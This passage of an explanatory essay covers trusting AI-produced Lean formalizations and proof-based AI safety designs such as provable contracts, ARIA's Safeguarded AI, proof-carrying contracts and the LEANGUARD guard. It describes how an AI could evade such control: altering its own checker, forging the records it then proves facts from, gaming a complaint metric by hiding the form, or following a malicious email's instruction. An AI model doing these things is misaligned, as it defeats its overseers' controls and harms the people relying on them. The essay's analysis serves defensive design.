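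The difficulty in the example is also more mathematical than linguistic. The textbook's author knows no better than the translator whether r exists. A translator could write "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This adds a condition that the author didn't state, but it shows readers exactly what the author left unproved, so they can decide whether to accept it.

Default values are still a practical danger, as the subtraction in the Goldbach example shows. Past attempts at large-scale translation give more reason for caution than the theorem does. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done,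 and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Another found that the parts proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection, but they show how badly model judges can fail at this task.

### Tools and tests for the reader

Software can reduce what a person has to read. OathTech's *lean-tcb* starts from a theorem and lists the definitions its meaning depends on. It includes the full text of each definition, because that text determines what the name means, but only the statement of each theorem it reaches, because the kernel has checked the proof. For a small example proving that 2 is prime, the list contains the theorem, the definitions of "prime" and "divides", and a count of 36 items from Lean's libraries.

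The tool can also warn when a later edit adds a definition to the list. It is experimental, its developers wrote most of it with AI assistance, and nobody has independently audited it. If a reader looks only at the listed definitions, the tool becomes part of the trusted core, because the reader could miss a mistake in a definition the tool left out.

*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggests putting these definitions in the protected file with the main statement, so that a person can read them all in one place. This works well when there are few definitions. For example, the statement of the strong prime number theorem, which an AI system had just proved in Lean, uses only one definition from outside Mathlib.

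Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to supply, for example by asking for a number greater than 37. Comparator then checks the answer's type and the proof, but it can't check whether the answer is of the intended kind. Lean's documentation for the tool therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person.

Rute also asks whether people can trust Mathlib's own definitions without reading them. One approach is to trace the definitions back to ones that many people have used and proved many theorems about. A mistake in such a definition would probably have made some expected theorem impossible to prove. Lean's public benchmark for AI provers takes advantage of this by preferring problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. Reviewers also read each problem before accepting it. But a shared library can't help with concepts it doesn't contain, and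 a wrong definition in the library would affect every theorem that depends on that definition.

Test cases can expose many errors with little effort. Trying a definition of "prime" on the number 1 reveals the missing condition in Sonny's file, and Karazoupis exposed the false Goldbach statement by evaluating it at 20. Many definitions concern infinite objects, however, and no program can evaluate them. People can check these definitions by proving consequences that the correct ones should have. Rute mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that supplied theorems meant to uniquely determine each of its definitions. A model can write the proofs, and a person then reads only the theorem statements.

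*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does something similar for 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. Höhn builds each group and proves how many elements it has and that it is simple. The smallest, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and a faulty definition would be unlikely to produce a group of exactly that size. Size alone isn't always enough, because two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size. Höhn tells these apart by counting certain classes of their elements. If someone also proved that Höhn's 15 groups are the same as those in Axiom's statement, these tests would cover more than half of the sporadic groups on Axiom's list.

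Language models can also help look for mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-6 about the lemma with the missing derivative, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, and they still had to confirm the result by hand, which they describe as highly time-consuming. Finding no mismatch would be weaker evidence than finding one, since the model might have missed something.

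All these aids assume a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. Such readers may have less to work with outside mathematics. In the discussion that Rute started, Tyler Josephson, whose group was preparing a large formalization project in science, expected to need many definitions that Mathlib lacks, in a field whose literature is much less precise. Even within mathematics, most people have to trust that the formal statement matches the paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it himself. Someone who can't read Lean also has to trust whoever compared the formal statement with the paper.

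## Safety proposals built on a checked core, and the tasks left to people

An AI agent that sends payments or operates machinery can do damage directly, whereas a false theorem does damage only when someone relies on it. Several proposals would therefore require the AI to prove, before each action, that the action obeys a formal rule. A proof checker would block any action without a valid proof.

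In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for basing safety on proof. They argue that testing can't protect people against an opponent cleverer than the testers, because a superintelligent attacker will find whatever hole the tests missed, whereas a proof covers every case. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, so on their account safety doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

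Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to release a virus. An AI that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would each require a proof before operating. They call secure hardware that enforces such a rule a *provable contract*. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people may change the other contracts, for example by a vote.

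The argument is right about theorems, but checkers can have bugs, as the 2026 attacks on Lean showed. The rules also vary greatly in how hard they are to state formally. One of the paper's suggested starting points, a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, is fairly easy to specify, but nobody knows how to specify that a molecule is safe for humans.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

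Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

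For a self-driving car, the world model covers the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification is a set of driving rules, some of which take priority over others. During the drive, a monitor tests whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so nearly all of the trusted core would be the model and the specification. The description of a single processor already made up most of Appel's trusted core, and a model of traffic would be far longer.

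A safety proof can also fail in practice because the model it relies on is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000, although the proof is equally valid in both cases.

The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models more than it supports using proofs, because bridge engineers work with approximate models and generous safety margins.

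### What became of ARIA's programme

Dalrymple took the idea to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The first plan, from early 2024, was for AI to do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that verifies its actions.

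In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to verification tools. It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

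Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, with aims such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

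These changes show that the plan depended on governments and companies agreeing to use gatekeepers, and better proofs can't secure that agreement. They don't show that gatekeepers fail, since the programme changed course before testing one on the scale of the first plan. Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start because much of what matters there is software, which people can specify exactly. Ammann cites an American defence project in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter.

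### Three designs from 2026

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output* for decisions that have to follow published rules, such as a tax calculation:

1. An authority publishes the rule as a test that a program can always settle.
2. The AI receives signed documents and returns an answer with a proof that the answer passes the test.
3. The user has independent validators check the proof, with software such as Rocq.
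4. Before acting, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, validator version and time on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment hides these items but stops the user from changing them later.
5. If an auditor asks, the user reveals the proof.

The ledger prevents the user from later claiming to have relied on a different answer, but it doesn't make the answer right. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave out false inputs and badly written rules. If a signed income statement omits half of someone's income, the AI can still prove that it calculated the tax correctly from that statement.

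A proof can also reveal private data. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, would translate the rule into polynomials, so that an agent can attach a short cryptographic proof and keep some of the data secret. In this translation, 0 means true and any positive number means false. "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a policy allows payments only in currency 1 and only to account 7 or account 9. For recipient r and currency c, the policy becomes

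(r − 7)²(r − 9)² + (c − 1)².

The expression equals 0 for a payment to account 9 in currency 1, so the policy allows that payment. It equals 1 for a payment to account 8, so the policy forbids that one. The agent's certificate names the policy and the proposed action and includes a proof that the expression equals 0. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

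The compiler that performs this translation has to be in the trusted core. If it turned this "and" into multiplication, any payment in currency 1 would give 0, whoever received it, and the agent could produce a valid certificate for a payment to a thief. Gabbay outlines the design and its mathematics, but the working cryptographic version is still in development.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) covers longer tasks, in which an agent decides what to do as it goes. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate.

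1. Both parties sign the formal contract and verify what software the *Airlock* is running. The Airlock is a sandbox that contains the agency's agent and holds the passport and a €300 fee.
2. When the agent wants to use a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. The contract's conditions must hold throughout the operation, whatever the outside world answers and whatever the agent can't see.
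3. The agent sends a proof. If the checker accepts it, the Airlock carries out the operation. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent learns why.
4. Once the agent proves that it has booked the trip and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, it refunds the fee.

If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent can't prove that doing so respects the contract, so the passport isn't sent. The Airlock doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack. The receiver writes the statement to be proved, as in Necula and Lee's system.

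The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests that agents could trade code in a similar way. A digital signature only shows who sent the code, and a sandbox that catches a program misbehaving can often only stop it. A proof can show before the code runs that it does its job.

| Design | What enters the trusted core |
|---|---|
| Proof-carrying output | The published rule, the signed inputs and the validators. Audits also rely on the ledger, its timestamps and the cryptography |
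| Cryptographic certificates | The rule, the compiler, the cryptographic proof system and its settings, and the data about the action |
| Proof-carrying contracts | The contract, the proof checker, the Airlock and its isolation of the agent, and the descriptions of what each tool can do |

### One payment under a written policy

Suppose a company's policy reads: "The purchasing agent may pay approved suppliers for goods that have arrived, up to €2,000 a month including fees." The agent has spent €1,050 this month and wants to pay €900 for chairs. The bank may charge a fee of up to €20, and a subscription payment of up to €25 may go out while the Airlock checks the proof.

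Ciliberto and colleagues' rules require the proof to cover the worst case, which is 1,050 + 900 + 20 + 25 = €1,995, so the payment can go ahead. If the fee could reach €30, the worst case would be €2,005 and the agent would have no proof, even if the bank usually charged €5. The agent could wait until the subscription charge had gone through and try again with the exact figure.

| Fact | What establishes it |
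|---|---|
| The worst-case total is at most €2,000 | The proof |
| The recipient's account number is on the approved list | The proof |
| A delivery record matches the order | The proof |
| The agent has spent €1,050 so far | The company's accounts |
| The bank never charges more than €20 | The bank's terms, as someone entered them in the tool's description |
| The account belongs to the chair supplier | Whoever compiled the list |
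| The chairs arrived | Whoever made the delivery record |
| A delivery record is what the policy means by "arrived" | Whoever wrote the formal policy |

If a dishonest agent can write to the delivery records, it can enter a delivery that never happened and then correctly prove that the record exists. The system that enforces the policy therefore has to take its facts from sources the agent can't change.

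### Proving the guard instead of each action

For rules this simple, a program can decide whether to allow a payment, so the agent doesn't need to prove anything. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind in Lean and proved once that its decision procedure follows the formal meaning of the policy. The guard takes its facts from the company's database and a record of past actions, and ignores an agent's claim that a customer has already agreed. Its trusted core includes the policy, the component that reads the database, and the assumption that every important action passes through the guard.

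Five Qwen models were tested as agents in simulated customer service. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The formal policy covers only the parts of the written policy that the guard can enforce on tools, so "no violations" refers only to those parts. A language model that judged the agents by the full written policy flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with it, though some of these flags may be the judge's mistakes.

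A second test used malicious instructions. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the strict policy gave the agents no permission to change any data. Success stayed the same in the telecom tasks, where legitimate work didn't require changing data.

The guard could also suggest corrections. If an account has €40 left in its budget and the agent tries to spend €70, Lean can propose €40 and prove that the policy allows it, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues found a provably allowed alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically within 2 milliseconds.

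A guard like this can enforce only rules that a program can decide immediately, and the people who write it have to foresee which actions could cause trouble. Ciliberto and colleagues let the agent take any action it can justify with a proof. This allows more flexible contracts, but the agent or a separate prover must be able to find the proofs.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that proofs are about symbols and that nobody has an exact model of the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified part of its landing computer, but no proof covered the landing itself or a defective transistor. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal genome. Proving a new virus harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. The talk *Formal Verification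 is Overrated* likens asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting one response. They add that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, though a model that allows for too much may leave nothing useful to prove. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the defender's model has to cover every plan that would work, not just the one an attacker needs.

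A more practical reply is to prove less. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could accept only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then be about the machine and wouldn't need a model of the human body. Somebody would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, and Ammann lists this kind of matching among the programme's remaining challenges.

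Another objection is that harm is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people disagree about borderline cases, and that a measurable substitute for harm can fail once a capable AI optimizes for it. For example, an agent that has to keep customer complaints low could hide the complaint form. Harm can also result from steps that each look harmless. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in another company's server, and ruling that out would require a model of the server that includes the bug.

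For a specific job, people can often set limits without defining harm in general, such as a rule that the passport may go only to the consulate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, but that doesn't provide a specification for a general assistant. In the travel contract, both parties appoint an "expert", a fixed model with a fixed prompt, to rate the hotels, and its verdict counts as the truth. The trusted core then includes a model judge, along with the blind spots that experiments have found in such judges.

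Finally, a proof about an action doesn't cover the neural network that chose it. If two hotels are both rated 8, the agency's agent can choose the one that pays the agency a commission, and its proof will still be valid. Ciliberto and colleagues say their system never inspects the agent's internals, which they see as an advantage because the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. However, the guarantee covers only what the contract mentions.

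Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems in use generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, they expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety, and that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Putting a guard around a neural network avoids the competitiveness problem, since the network can stay as capable as before.

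### What people still have to do

Someone has to choose the policy. An AI that chose its own could pick one that allows whatever it already planned to do. A checker can confirm that a payment stays within €2,000, but no theorem shows that €2,000 is the right limit or how much blackout risk is worth accepting for cheaper electricity. People who would bear the risks may disagree, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want such limits to come from collective deliberation.

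People also have to decide whether to accept the axioms, because of the limit that Gödel and Löb found. If an AI used a stronger theory to prove the axioms sound, people would still have to decide whether to accept that theory. This limit also stops an agent that acts only on proofs from simply approving a successor that reasons in the same theory.

People have to review the specification because only they can say what they meant. AI can help by drafting rules and finding cases where two drafts disagree, but a person has to decide which draft gives the intended result. Sankar and colleagues used an automated tool to draft their policies and then corrected the rules by hand. Reviewing a specification can be slow because a short statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Ammann expects specifications and their assumptions to become a growing share of what people have to trust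 as AI produces more of the proofs.

The core also needs protection from the system it checks. An AI that can alter its checker can make it accept anything, and the altered checker may not reveal the change. Philipp's protective tools had this weakness because they ran under the agents' own account. A meta-contract could require a vote before anyone replaces the checker, but no further contract protects the top-level contract, so people outside the system have to control the accounts, keys and hardware that enforce it.

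Many outputs will have no certificate, and blocking them all isn't always safe. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent can't prove that an urgent order for oxygen stays within the budget, blocking the order could lead to deaths. People at the hospital have to decide beforehand which uncertified actions to block, which to allow and which to refer to a person. A model could recommend what to do, but its recommendation would be another output without a certificate. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) adds records of human approval to an action's certificate. These can help an auditor find out who approved an order, but not whether they were right to approve it.
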